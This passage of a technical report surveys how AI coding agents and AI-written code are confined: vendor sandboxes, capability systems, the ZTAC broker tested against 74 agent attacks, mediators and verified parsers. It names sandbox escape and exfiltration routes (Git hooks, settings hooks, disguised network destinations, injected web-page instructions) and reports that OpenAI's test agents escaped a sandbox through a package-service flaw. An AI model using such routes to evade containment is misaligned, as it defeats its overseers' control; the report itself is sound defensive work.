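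The table below summarises local sandboxes as their developers describe them. The sources are Anthropic for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, GitHub (2026) for Copilot, Haugland for Cursor, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, and Zed for its code editor. Bubblewrap is a tool that builds a sandbox from Linux namespaces.

| Tool | macOS | Linux | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
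| Claude Code | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | Off until the user enables it |
| Codex | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap and seccomp | On, with no network access and writes only in the workspace |
| Copilot | Microsoft MXC | Microsoft MXC | Off until the user enables it (public preview) |
| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | Agent asks before leaving the sandbox, usually for internet access |
| Gemini CLI | Seatbelt or a container | Container, optionally with gVisor | User enables it; the default Seatbelt profile allows network access and most reads |
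| Zed | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | On, with no network access and writes only in the project |

A product's sandbox may confine only part of the product. In Claude Code and Copilot, the local sandbox confines the shell commands the AI runs. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and add-on tool servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has changed a setting. A command that fails inside the sandbox can also run again outside it, usually after the user or a second AI model approves.

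A permitted write can also lead to an escape. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, can run scripts called hooks from a project's `.git` folder. If an agent could write a hook there, Git might later run it outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Codex and Zed therefore block writes to that folder even though it is inside the project.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a related weakness in Claude Code. The tool read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a hook that an attacker had placed in those settings could run before the protection was in place, as Kelly and Fuh's malicious library did. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the settings.

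Network limits can be weaker than a list of approved sites suggests. Claude Code's network filter allows or blocks a connection based on the site name the program supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could disguise its destination, and that approving a broad site such as GitHub can let data leak out. File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic notes that an agent with no network limits could leak a user's private keys, while one with no file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

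The vendors have mostly published measurements of convenience. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and that sandboxing reduced requests by 84%. Fewer requests may help people pay attention to those that remain, but none of these figures measures how often a sandbox stopped harmful code.

Process restrictions work better against a careless agent than against an adversarial generator. On Linux, the confined commands still call the host kernel, where OpenAI's system found 948 flaws. A seccomp filter may block access to some of them.

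Hosted services can use heavier isolation. Anthropic runs code from its claude.ai chat service in gVisor, and its desktop product Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine. GitHub gives each Copilot cloud session a temporary Linux environment. OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in containers and, before the agent starts work, removes any passwords or keys needed for setup. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have been dependable, but a network filter the company wrote itself failed.

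## Capabilities: giving each component only the authority it needs

A sandbox sets one boundary around a whole program, and all the code inside can use whatever the boundary permits. With capabilities, each component receives references to the things its task needs and can reach nothing else.

### A file converter with two handles

Suppose an AI system writes a converter that turns a spreadsheet into a plain text table. A user starts it by typing its name and the names of two files, `sales.xlsx` and `sales.txt`. The converter receives the names as text and asks the operating system to open the files. The operating system checks whether the user may open them, but not whether they are the files the user named.

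The converter therefore has *ambient authority*, which is permission that a program holds because of who runs it and that all its code can use without naming it. Any line could open the user's email or private keys. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, make the same point about `cp`, the Unix command for copying files. Because `cp` receives file names as text, it has to be able to open any file the user might name, so it cannot work with less than the user's full file access.

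The program that starts the converter (the launcher) could instead open both files and pass the converter two handles, one for reading the spreadsheet and one for writing the table. Unix shells do this when a user types `cat < sales.txt > copy.txt`. The shell opens the files, and `cat` copies from one handle to the other without needing either name. But on an ordinary Unix system, `cat` could still open other files by name, so passing handles confines a program only if the system also removes its ambient authority.

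With that authority gone, a reviewer has fewer questions to ask of the converter's code:

| Question | Run as the user | Given two handles |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read other files? | Check all code and libraries | No |
| Can it change or delete other files? | Check all code and libraries | No |
| Can it send the spreadsheet over the network? | Check all code and libraries | No |
| Are the figures in the table correct? | Check code or output | Check code or output |
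| Could the table harm a program that opens it later? | Check code or output | Check code or output |

The TCB has to include the launcher, which must open the right files, and the isolation kernel, which enforces the limits on the handles. Someone also has to decide which handles each program gets.

### Rules for holding and passing capabilities

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) gives the classical definition of a capability as a pair *(o, R)*, where *o* is an object's name and *R* is a set of access rights. A component may perform operation *r* on the object named *o* only if it holds a capability *(o, R)* with *r* in *R*.

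Capabilities are *unforgeable*, so a component cannot make one out of ordinary data, even if it knows a file's name or memory address. Component A can give component B a capability only if A holds both that capability and one that lets it send messages to B. A component that creates an object receives the first capability to it, and the new object starts with only the capabilities its creator gives it.

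These rules limit what untrusted code can ever reach, a property Miller and Shapiro summarize as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose the converter and the network are in separate groups, meaning that no chain of capabilities, followed in either direction, links them. One existing component can gain a capability to another only if some component already has capabilities to both, so the two were already in the same group. A new component joins its creator's group. Separate groups therefore stay separate, and the converter can never reach the network.

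The argument holds whatever the components' code does, provided the enforcement mechanism is correct. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from it.

Passing a capability to another component is called *delegation*. The converter could give a parsing library its handle for the spreadsheet and keep the handle for the table. A component can also pass on a weaker capability, *(o, R′)*, where *R′* has fewer rights than *R*. This is called *attenuation*. In many systems a capability is a reference to a software object and permits everything that object offers, so a component attenuates access by creating a small intermediary that forwards, for example, only read requests.

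### The confused deputy

Besides giving a program more access than it needs, ambient authority can make a correct program misuse the access it does need. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, about eleven years earlier. He changed inessential details. It unfolded as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
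2. The company changed the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

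The compiler is a *deputy* because it acts for two parties, the user who runs it and the company that licensed it. It was confused because it could not specify to the operating system whose authority to use. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong, without any edit, when the company granted the licence, so a reviewer reading only that later change could easily have missed the problem.

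The obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. Checking for the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection.

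In a capability system, the company would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. The compiler would use the company's capability to record statistics and the user's to write debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for it to supply, and typing its name would have no effect. Because a capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, the compiler could no longer use one party's permission to open a file that another party chose.

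Capabilities do not make confusion impossible. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares a careless deputy to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. A programmer can also bring the problem back by giving a service a capability for a whole directory and letting clients choose files in it by name. An AI agent that reads web pages while holding its user's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler, since a page's author can supply instructions that the agent carries out with those permissions.

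### What a component can cause through others

A list of a component's capabilities can understate what the component can do. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, distinguishes *permission*, the right to act directly on an object, from *authority*, the ability to cause effects directly or through other components. In his example, Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but he has authority to write to it because Alice has permission and writes whatever he asks her to.

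The converter could gain authority in the same way. Suppose it also holds a capability for an error-reporting service, which sends any text it receives to a server outside the company. The converter has no permission to use the network, but it can send the whole spreadsheet to that server by putting it in an error report.

Miller describes several ways to estimate a component's authority. An exact answer depends on how every program involved will behave, which is intractable to work out in general. The simplest safe estimate assumes that every component will do anything its connections allow. It never misses a danger, but it rejects many harmless designs. A tighter estimate assumes the worst of most components and takes account of how a few known ones behave. With *EA* for the actual eventual authority, *BA* for the estimate that uses known behaviour and *TA* for the one that uses connections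 alone, the relation is:

*EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA*

When code is AI-written, *BA* shows which parts are worth reading. A reviewer can assume the converter is hostile and read only the error-reporting service. If the service accepts nothing except a number from a fixed list of error codes, the converter can no longer send the spreadsheet as text, though a hostile one could still leak its contents slowly through its choice of codes. Miller stated these ideas informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

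"Least privilege" can mean least permission or least authority. A component with the fewest possible permissions might still have far more authority than its task needs, because of the services it can call.

### Taking access back and finding out who has it

Miller, Yee and Shapiro show how to cut off the access a capability gives, though they accept critics' long-standing objection that nobody can take back the capability itself once a component holds it. Suppose a company wants an AI-written report generator to use its customer database for one day. The launcher creates a forwarder, which passes requests to the database, and a switch that controls the forwarder. It gives the generator the forwarder and keeps the switch. At the end of the day, the launcher uses the switch to make the forwarder drop its reference to the database. The generator still holds a capability for the forwarder, but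 that capability is now useless, and so are any copies the generator gave to other components.

David Redell described this method in 1974. It works only if the launcher sets up the forwarder before granting access, and Miller and Shapiro add that the database must not give its clients a direct reference to itself. No form of revocation can recall data the generator has already copied.

Miller and colleagues trace the objection to comparing capabilities to physical keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. If capabilities worked like that, critics would be right that they can't be revoked and that a program holding them can't be confined. In the systems the paper defends, a program can be confined because it can pass a capability only to recipients it already has a capability to reach. Access can be revoked if the program is given a capability to a forwarder instead of the object.

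Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in a mailing-list thread on *Capability Myths Demolished*, praised the paper but thought replies like this one were a bit of a cheat because they answer complaints by extending the model. The forwarder, however, is an ordinary object that passes on messages, so it requires no new kind of capability. Leichter does have a point about convenience. The owner of a file with an *access control list*, a list of the users allowed to open it, can revoke access by deleting an entry, whereas in a capability system someone must have planned for revocation beforehand.

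Capability systems are harder to defend on auditing. As Miller and Shapiro recount, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert argued in 1984 that when an attacker has compromised an object, the security officer must be able to find out who has access to it. With an access control list, the officer can at least look this up directly. In a capability system, the references are scattered among the components that hold them, so Karger and Herbert proposed a way to list everyone with permission to use an object.

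Miller and Shapiro reply that such a list would leave out the report generator, which reaches the database only through a forwarder. The list becomes less informative as programmers restrict access more carefully. They conclude that an auditor has to examine authority, including how intermediaries behave. An access control list has a similar gap, because it omits anyone who receives copies from an authorised reader. A list of permissions is therefore inadequate, but the officer still has to trace references and read the intermediaries' code, which is practical only if the intermediaries are few and small.

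### From operating systems to processors

Some systems use the word "capability" for something else. Duffy warns in *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (2015) that the "POSIX capabilities" in Linux and Android are closer to conventional access control. They are a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine.

Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, builds on Unix file handles. The launcher can limit the converter's handles to reading or writing and then put the process into *capability mode*, which it cannot leave. FreeBSD's isolation kernel then refuses requests to open files by their global names. The process can still use its existing handles, and it can open files inside any directory it has a handle for. Capsicum removes ambient authority without replacing Unix, but the whole FreeBSD kernel stays in the TCB. seL4 also uses capabilities,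 but its isolation kernel is much smaller.

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) works similarly for WebAssembly modules. The runtime supplies directory handles when a module starts, and the module opens files relative to them. The runtime must ensure that a path that appears to lie inside a directory doesn't lead outside it.

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a memory address that a faulty program can change to point anywhere. CHERI adds limits on the pointer's memory range and permitted operations, and a hidden tag that marks the pointer as valid. Programs can narrow the limits but not widen them. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the result can't be used as a pointer. A parser with a capability for a 4,096-byte buffer can't use it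 to read byte 4,097. CHERI protects only memory, so other software has to control access to files and networks. Revoking a capability is also laborious, because programs copy pointers freely and the system has to search memory for the copies.

A programming language can treat ordinary object references as capabilities if it has no features that let code bypass them. Miller notes that C++ does not meet this condition because it lets a program turn a number into a pointer. Java also falls short, because its mutable global variables let two objects communicate without a reference between them. The E language avoids both problems, and so does Joe-E, a restricted version of Java.

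| Implementation | What a capability refers to | What enforces it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Files, directories, network connections | FreeBSD's isolation kernel | Large TCB |
| WASI | Mainly files and directories | WebAssembly runtime | Runtime must resolve paths correctly |
| CHERI | Ranges of memory | Processor | No direct control over files or networks |
| E, Joe-E | Software objects | Language implementation | Code has to use the restricted language |

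### Capability types for AI agents

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the language approach to code that an AI agent writes during a task. The agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly. Scala's type system records which capabilities each piece of code may use. If `f` is a file, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes some text, returns no result and may use `f`. Before the code runs, the compiler rejects any part that uses an undeclared capability.

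The compiler also limits how long access lasts. If a program receives a file-system capability for one block of code, the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it after the block ends, for example inside a function that the block returns. Odersky and colleagues report that agents wrote such code with no significant loss in task performance.

The design removes the agent and its model from the TCB, but the Scala compiler, the runtime and the library that performs the real actions must all be correct. The compiler must also forbid features that could hide a capability, such as unchecked type conversions. Library authors can exempt a module from these restrictions by declaring it safe, but someone has to check that module by hand.

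*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same kind of checking to programs that leave a gap for a model to fill with code. The variables available at the gap are the model's permissions, so a programmer can grant read access at one step and withhold it at the next. If a model reads a file containing hidden instructions at a gap, it cannot send the file's contents anywhere if no network capability is available there.

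Other designs check the agent's requests instead of restricting its language. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as *Cap[e, φ]*, where *e* is a type of effect, such as writing a file, and *φ* is a test that the request's details must pass. The software that runs the agent holds the capabilities, and the model never does. For a file, *φ* checks that the path lies inside a permitted directory after resolving any links. For a shell command, *φ* parses the text and checks it against what the agent may run, so the protection depends on how well the program's behavior can be predicted from that text.

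*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capability also specify when it expires, whether the agent may delegate it, and what approval it needs. It also recommends testing whether revocation works in the middle of a long action, which matters for agents that run for hours.

### "Names Are Not Objects"

Most tools still refer to files and programs by name, and a name may not lead where a reviewer expects. A path can be a link to a different file, and someone can change the link after the path is checked but before it is used. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) argues that many exploits against coding agents share this cause, and presents a system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), to address it.

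ZTAC runs the agent in a sandbox that gives it no direct access to the contents of its own project. The agent has to send each request to a *broker*, the only component that can open project files, start programs or use the network. The broker first identifies the object a request refers to. For a file, it records the file system's identifying number, which stays the same whichever name the request used. It then applies the policy to that object and, when it opens the file, checks that it is the same one.

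Human approvals work the same way. When the policy requires approval, the reviewer sees the actual file or operation, and the approval covers only that file or operation. It can be used once, within ten minutes. The broker starts programs in a separate sandbox, which it generates from the same policy.

The trusted code that Commey wrote comes to 3,164 lines of Rust, without tests or external libraries. The macOS kernel and its sandbox, the policy's author and the human reviewer also have to be reliable. Commey tested ZTAC and simpler arrangements against 74 attacks:

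| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Workflows completed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 7 |
| The same list with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 7 |
| Broker without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 of the attacks outright and held 14 for a human decision. The other two succeeded by sending secret data in disguised form to a destination the policy allowed. The suite also reproduced the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents, of which ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

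Without the agent's sandbox, ten attacks succeeded by going around the broker, which shows why a reference monitor must be impossible to bypass. When Commey removed human approval and let sensitive requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded. He did not study how accurately reviewers decide or how quickly they tire of being asked, so the test doesn't show how many of the 14 attacks held for approval a real reviewer would have stopped.

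The delay is small for most uses. A request that does no work takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker writes a record to disk so that no one can replay the request. The programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. The loss of function is more serious. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval requests, but failed three of seven complete workflows. The three failures were in routine developer tasks: creating an isolated Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing all edited files in a single step.

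Commey, the paper's sole author, built both ZTAC and the test suite. He used scripted requests rather than an AI agent, tested on one small Python project, and approximated the sandboxes of commercial tools instead of running the tools. While building the suite and reviewing the code, he found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them the kind of mismatch between names and objects that it was meant to prevent. He fixed all eight, but kept finding new ways to disguise an object as he added attacks. The two successes out of 74 therefore apply to known attacks and are little evidence of how ZTAC would fare against an attacker who studied it.

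The broker also cannot control the later effects of some of the agent's permitted work. A build script or test that the agent edits runs with the developer's permissions the next time the developer builds the project. Commey concludes that only a review of the change can show whether such a file is safe.

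## Checking every effect at a narrow interface

The broker in Commey's ZTAC is a *mediator*, a trusted component that checks requests for certain effects before performing them, and is the only component that can perform them. Untrusted code can only request these effects, so a reviewer can concentrate on the mediator and the requests it accepts, however long the untrusted code is. This reduces review the most when the interface is narrow, meaning that there are few kinds of request and each can contain little. The errors a mediator can catch depend on the information it has. With a list of the files a program may write, it can block writes to any other file. To block incorrect writes to a permitted file, it also needs information about what the program was supposed to write.

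### A login server in two parts

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, is an early and well-documented example. Its server needs superuser privileges, which give full control of the machine, to check passwords and start sessions, but it also reads data from strangers on the internet. An exploitable bug anywhere in the server could therefore give an attacker that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided the server into a privileged *monitor* and an unprivileged child process, a design called *privilege separation*.

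The child handles all network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account and sees an empty directory as its entire file system. A login with a password goes through these steps:

1. The child asks the monitor for the numbers it needs to set up encryption, and then for a signature made with the server's private key. It receives the signature but never the key, and it can make each request only once.
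2. The child passes on the user's name. The monitor checks whether that user may log in and remembers the name.
3. The child passes on the password, and the monitor replies that it is right or wrong.
4. If the password is right, the monitor starts a new child that has the user's permissions and no others.

At each step, the monitor accepts only the requests allowed at that step and shuts down if it receives any other. Without these rules, it could become a confused deputy, using its privileges on behalf of an attacker who had taken over the child process.

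Provos and colleagues counted the lines on each side of the division:

| Code | Privileged lines | Unprivileged lines | Privileged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 3,403 | 10,360 | 25% |
| Libraries it uses | 4,988 | 7,229 | 41% |
| Total | 8,391 | 17,589 | 32% |

The monitor accounts for only 900 of the privileged lines. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 lines of existing code and added about 3,000 to make the division. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

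"Preventing Privilege Escalation" estimates that splitting OpenSSH into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child would stop two thirds of new bugs from giving an attacker extra privileges, assuming that bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code. The paper's review of five known vulnerabilities is better evidence. Each could have given an attacker superuser privileges, and the split would have contained all five, including some discovered after it was built. One was in the zlib compression library, so even a perfect review of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it. An attacker who exploited such a bug would still control the child and, after a login, would have the logged-in user's permissions.

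Privilege separation later became mandatory in OpenSSH, but the privileged part still needs careful review, because a single careless change there can undo the protection however well the rest is confined. An advisory on Openwall (2024) describes a flaw that let an attacker take full control of many Linux machines without logging in. The flaw was in the privileged monitor, which was not sandboxed. Developers had fixed the same problem years earlier, but a later edit accidentally removed the fix.

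### What a device driver can reach

OpenSSH's monitor mostly checks whether the child process may make a request at that point in the login. A *device driver*, the code that operates a disk or network card, needs closer checking because it can do damage with commands it is allowed to send. *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) notes that drivers make up more than half the source code of many operating system kernels and have up to seven times the bug rate of other kernel code.

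Drivers are also hard to confine. Copying all data through the processor would be slow, so the driver gives the device the address of a memory buffer and the device transfers the data itself. This is *direct memory access* (DMA). The processor's usual memory protection doesn't apply to these transfers, so a driver that supplies the wrong address can make a disk overwrite the isolation kernel. An *IOMMU* is hardware between the devices and memory that limits which addresses each device can reach. The payroll server described earlier needs one to stop its network card from accessing the salaries.

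An IOMMU controls where data goes in memory, but it can't check the rest of a command. It can't stop a driver from damaging a device, for example, or from making the device flood the processor with interrupts. Williams and colleagues therefore added a reference monitor to Nexus, a research operating system, and ran the drivers outside its kernel. A short specification for each device lists the operations that are safe in each state, and a compiler turns it into a monitor. If a driver attempts anything else, the system stops it and resets the device.

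The confined driver for an Intel network card moved data about as fast as a trusted Linux driver but used more processor time. The drivers no longer belonged to the trusted computing base (TCB), but the monitor, the specifications, the compiler for those specifications and the devices still did. Williams and colleagues chose not to check whether a driver did what applications expected, so their monitor would stop a dangerous command but let through a safe one that did the wrong job.

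### Comparing each command with the original request

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a mediator that would also catch commands that do the wrong job. It is meant for components that an AI model writes from a specification and rewrites whenever the specification changes or a defect appears, which lets the model tune the code to each device and workload. Developers of such systems usually check a new version by running it, and generate another if the results are wrong. That is reasonable for a database query, which they can run again, but a disk write that destroys data can't be undone. An adversarial generator can also hide a harmful command where no test will trigger it.

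Developers could instead require a proof that each version is correct. Hu and colleagues object that proofs protect the device only if the generator supplies one every time, the mathematical model of the hardware is complete, the compiler is reliable, and the machine runs exactly the code that the proof covers. If any of these assumptions fails, a harmful command may reach the device without warning. Hu and colleagues accept that a system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator.

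In their design the driver cannot touch the device, use DMA or call the rest of the kernel. Suppose the kernel wants to write eight disk blocks, numbered 100 to 107, from memory buffer B. The mediator keeps a copy of the request and passes it to the driver. The exchange then has four steps:

1. *Observe.* The driver asks which slots in the device's command queue are free. With the answer it receives a token that it cannot forge. The token is tied to this request and to the information the driver has just seen, and it expires.
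2. *Propose.* The driver submits a command along with the token. Because of a bug or a hostile author, it asks to write eight blocks from buffer B starting at block 200.
3. *Validate.* The mediator takes a lock, so that no other command can change its records during the check. It rejects the token if the driver has used it before, or if it has expired or gone out of date. It then compares the operation, block number, length and buffer with its own copy of the kernel's request. The driver may choose only the queue slot, which has to be free. Because 200 is not 100, the mediator rejects the command and nothing reaches the disk.
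4. *Commit.* Had the command matched, the mediator would have performed the write itself, read the result from the device and reported it to the kernel. The specification lists the possible results, so the mediator does not depend on the driver's account of what happened.

Other protections would have let this write through. The IOMMU can check that buffer B is the right buffer, but it has no access to block numbers. A safety monitor like the one in Nexus can check that 200 is a valid block, but it has no record of which block the kernel requested. Tests would catch the error only if they included a write that triggered it.

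Hu and colleagues aim for a guarantee they call *committed-trace safety*, which means that the effects performed so far always form the beginning of some sequence that the specification allows. The guarantee depends on the specification and the mediator being correct, and on nothing being able to bypass the mediator. It does not cover leaks through timing. The mediator also cannot make an idle driver do its work, and there are other properties that no monitor can enforce.

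This is a position paper, and Hu and colleagues have not implemented the design, proved anything about it or measured it.

### Six conditions for a mediator

The check on block 200 is simple because the kernel's request and the driver's command both name a block. Suppose AI writes the file system instead, and the mediator still sits just in front of the disk. When a program requests a new directory, the file system turns this into several writes to numbered blocks. The mediator receives only the block numbers and raw data, so it has nothing to compare with the program's request.

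Hu and colleagues use this contrast to explain six conditions that decide whether mediation is possible:

| Condition | What it requires | Driver's device commands | File system's raw block writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | A write command is labelled as a write | The same write could create, remove or rename a directory, or corrupt it |
| Spec-input observability | The mediator sees everything the specification's rule depends on | It has the request and the list of permitted buffers | The user's permissions never reach the disk layer |
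| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects into operations and order them | One command is one operation, and the lock fixes the order | Writes from different operations mingle without labels |
| Completeness | Every outside change passes through the mediator | The IOMMU blocks transfers the mediator has not approved | The same protection is necessary |
| Outcome enumerability | The possible results form a complete list | Success, error or partial write | A similar list is necessary |
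| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate request | The driver proposes a flush and the device confirms it | Fails if survival depends only on the order of writes |

The last condition is necessary because a disk can report a successful write before the data would survive a crash. A *flush* is a command to the disk to make the data permanent.

Good engineering can provide completeness, outcome enumerability and explicit durability at either level. It can't easily provide the other three for raw block writes, because the necessary information is gone by the time a write reaches the disk. To recover that information, the mediator would have to reproduce much of the file system, including how it handles simultaneous operations and recovers from crashes. The mediator would then be about as hard to check as the code it was meant to confine.

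Hu and colleagues therefore recommend placing the mediator at the interface that the specification describes. For a file system, this is the point where a request still names the directory and the user. The overhead is higher than for a driver, because the mediator has to keep its own record of every file name and a digest, or short fingerprint, of each file's contents. For a disk driver, it has to track only the pending requests, the free queue slots and the permitted buffers.

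### What regeneration costs

Hu and colleagues claim that the check still works after the code is regenerated. An AI model could rewrite the driver every day and nobody would have to repeat a proof, because the mediator and the specification would stay the same and the new driver would gain no authority. They do not claim that their design makes the TCB smaller. The mediator needs its own records, a specification and a compiler for it, and *adapters*, which turn an approved command into the signals a device expects.

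In the earlier comparison of review effort, *CK* stays fixed by design however often the driver changes. An experiment is still needed to find out whether *CK* is low enough to be worthwhile. Hu and colleagues leave open how large the mediator would be, how much its lock would slow the device and how often a driver would have to start again because its token was out of date. They call it a "fair doubt" whether the approach would be worthwhile for drivers. The results from Nexus suggest that checking every interaction with a device can be fast enough, but that monitor did not have to compare commands with the kernel's requests. A real system would also need time limits or a backup driver, in case the driver proposes nothing.

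### Values that change between check and use

A mediator can make the right decision and still perform the wrong action if the request changes after the check. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. ZTAC guards against one version, in which an attacker redirects a file link after the broker has checked it. Another arises when two programs share memory.

Microsoft's Hyper-V runs virtual machines, called guests, and a component in the host kernel passes network packets to and from them. To avoid copying, guest and host can share the memory that holds a packet. Suppose a guest sends a packet whose length field contains 100. The host checks that 100 bytes will fit into its buffer. The guest then changes the field to 60,000, and the host reads the field again and copies 60,000 bytes, overwriting its own memory past the end of the buffer. Reading a value twice in this way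 is called a *double fetch*.

Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, prevent this by never reading any byte more than once. The host checks the packet and copies what it needs into its own memory in a single pass. The guest can still change a byte before the host reads it, but it gains nothing, because it could have sent that value in the first place.

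Linux has a similar weakness in a feature that lets one process inspect another's system call and then allow it to continue. The confined program can change the call's arguments after the inspection, so Hu and colleagues do not rely on this feature for confinement. Their mediator performs the effect itself. It also rechecks the token after taking the lock, in case the queue has changed since the driver read it.

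### Messages that two programs read differently

The mediator and the component that carries out the request must also interpret each message the same way. Suppose a command gives a block number as two bytes, 00 and 64 in hexadecimal. The number is 100 if the more significant byte comes first and 25,600 if it comes last. If the mediator reads 100 and forwards the original bytes to an adapter that reads 25,600, the disk overwrites the wrong block even though the check succeeded.

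Code that turns bytes into a structured message is a *parser*, and disagreements between parsers have led to real attacks. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2019) describes one against TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. One TLS message carries data for setting up a shared key but has no field identifying which of several methods the data is for, so the receiver has to infer the method from earlier messages. Attackers exploited this to make a receiver interpret data for one method as data for another.

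Parsers can also be too tolerant. Some programs that checked digital signatures ignored extra bytes at the end of the signed data. For certain keys, an attacker could choose those bytes to forge a signature without the private key. Ramananandro and colleagues report that variants of this attack have worked against dozens of programs.

They define a secure parser to exclude such ambiguity. Let *p* be a parser that takes a string of bytes and either returns a message or rejects the string. It is secure if it meets two requirements:

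- *Non-malleability:* if *p* accepts *x* and *y*, and *p(x) = p(y)*, then *x = y*.
- *Completeness:* for every valid message *m*, there is some *x* with *p(x) = m*.

Together these mean that every valid message has exactly one form in bytes. An attacker can't alter the bytes of a signed message while leaving its meaning unchanged, which is what the signature forgeries relied on.

### Parsers that come with a proof

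Programmers often write parsers by hand in C, where a single missing check can let an attacker reach memory outside the message. In 2019, developers added such a missing check to Linux's code for reading TCP headers, which was then about 20 years old. EverParse generates a parser from a description of the format and proves that the parser matches the description. Swamy and colleagues extended it into EverParse3D, for use inside ordinary C programs.

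Their description of a TCP header includes this rule:

*20 ≤ 4 × DataOffset ≤ SegmentLength*

The *DataOffset* field gives the length of the header in units of four bytes. The rule requires the header to be at least 20 bytes long and to end within the packet. EverParse3D translates the whole description into F\*, a programming language with tools for checking proofs, and then produces C code. The proof shows that the code stays within the message's memory, has no arithmetic overflows, accepts only messages that fit the description, and reads no byte twice.

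Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V's network component. Swamy and colleagues described four of its protocols in 5,026 lines, from which the tool generated about 22,400 lines of C in 82 seconds. A reviewer therefore has less than a quarter as many lines to read, and those lines state the format's rules directly. The new parsers met Microsoft's requirement that they add no more than 2% to the processing time per byte. According to later slides for a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, there are about 6,000 lines of description and 30,000 lines of C, and the verified code checks every network packet passing through Hyper-V.

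A separate security team reviewed the parsers and tested them, partly by fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing found no bugs in the parsing code. Some fuzzers became ineffective because the parsers rejected all their malformed packets, so none reached the code behind the parsers. Swamy and colleagues could not publish the full security review or detailed performance measurements.

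The proof covers the parsers but not the rest of the network component, which could still mishandle a valid packet. It also depends on the F\* tools and the C compiler being correct. Even if the code matches the description, the description may not match the real format, so someone who knows the format has to read the description. This is still true when AI helps produce the parser, as in 3DGen, a 2025 tool on the *EverParse* project's publication list.

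According to *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), commercial uses of proven parsers had mostly involved flat network formats, in which fields follow one another. Messages between AI agents are often nested, with one structure inside another. *CBCL* (2026) presents a parser for such messages, with a proof that it accepts exactly the messages its grammar allows. The proof covers only that parser, so another program that reads the same message with different code could still handle it differently.

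Some of the mediator's checks can go into the description too. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) includes the rules for access requests in the message format, so EverParse generates the code that enforces them. A request that breaks a rule then fails the same way as a malformed message.

### Services the confined code can reach

A mediator often passes an approved request to another service, such as a database or a server that supplies software packages. If that service can do things that the confined code cannot, the confinement holds only if the code can't get the service to do them. Every service the confined code can reach therefore becomes part of the TCB for the confinement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from a sandbox by exploiting a flaw in a package service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical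 report.

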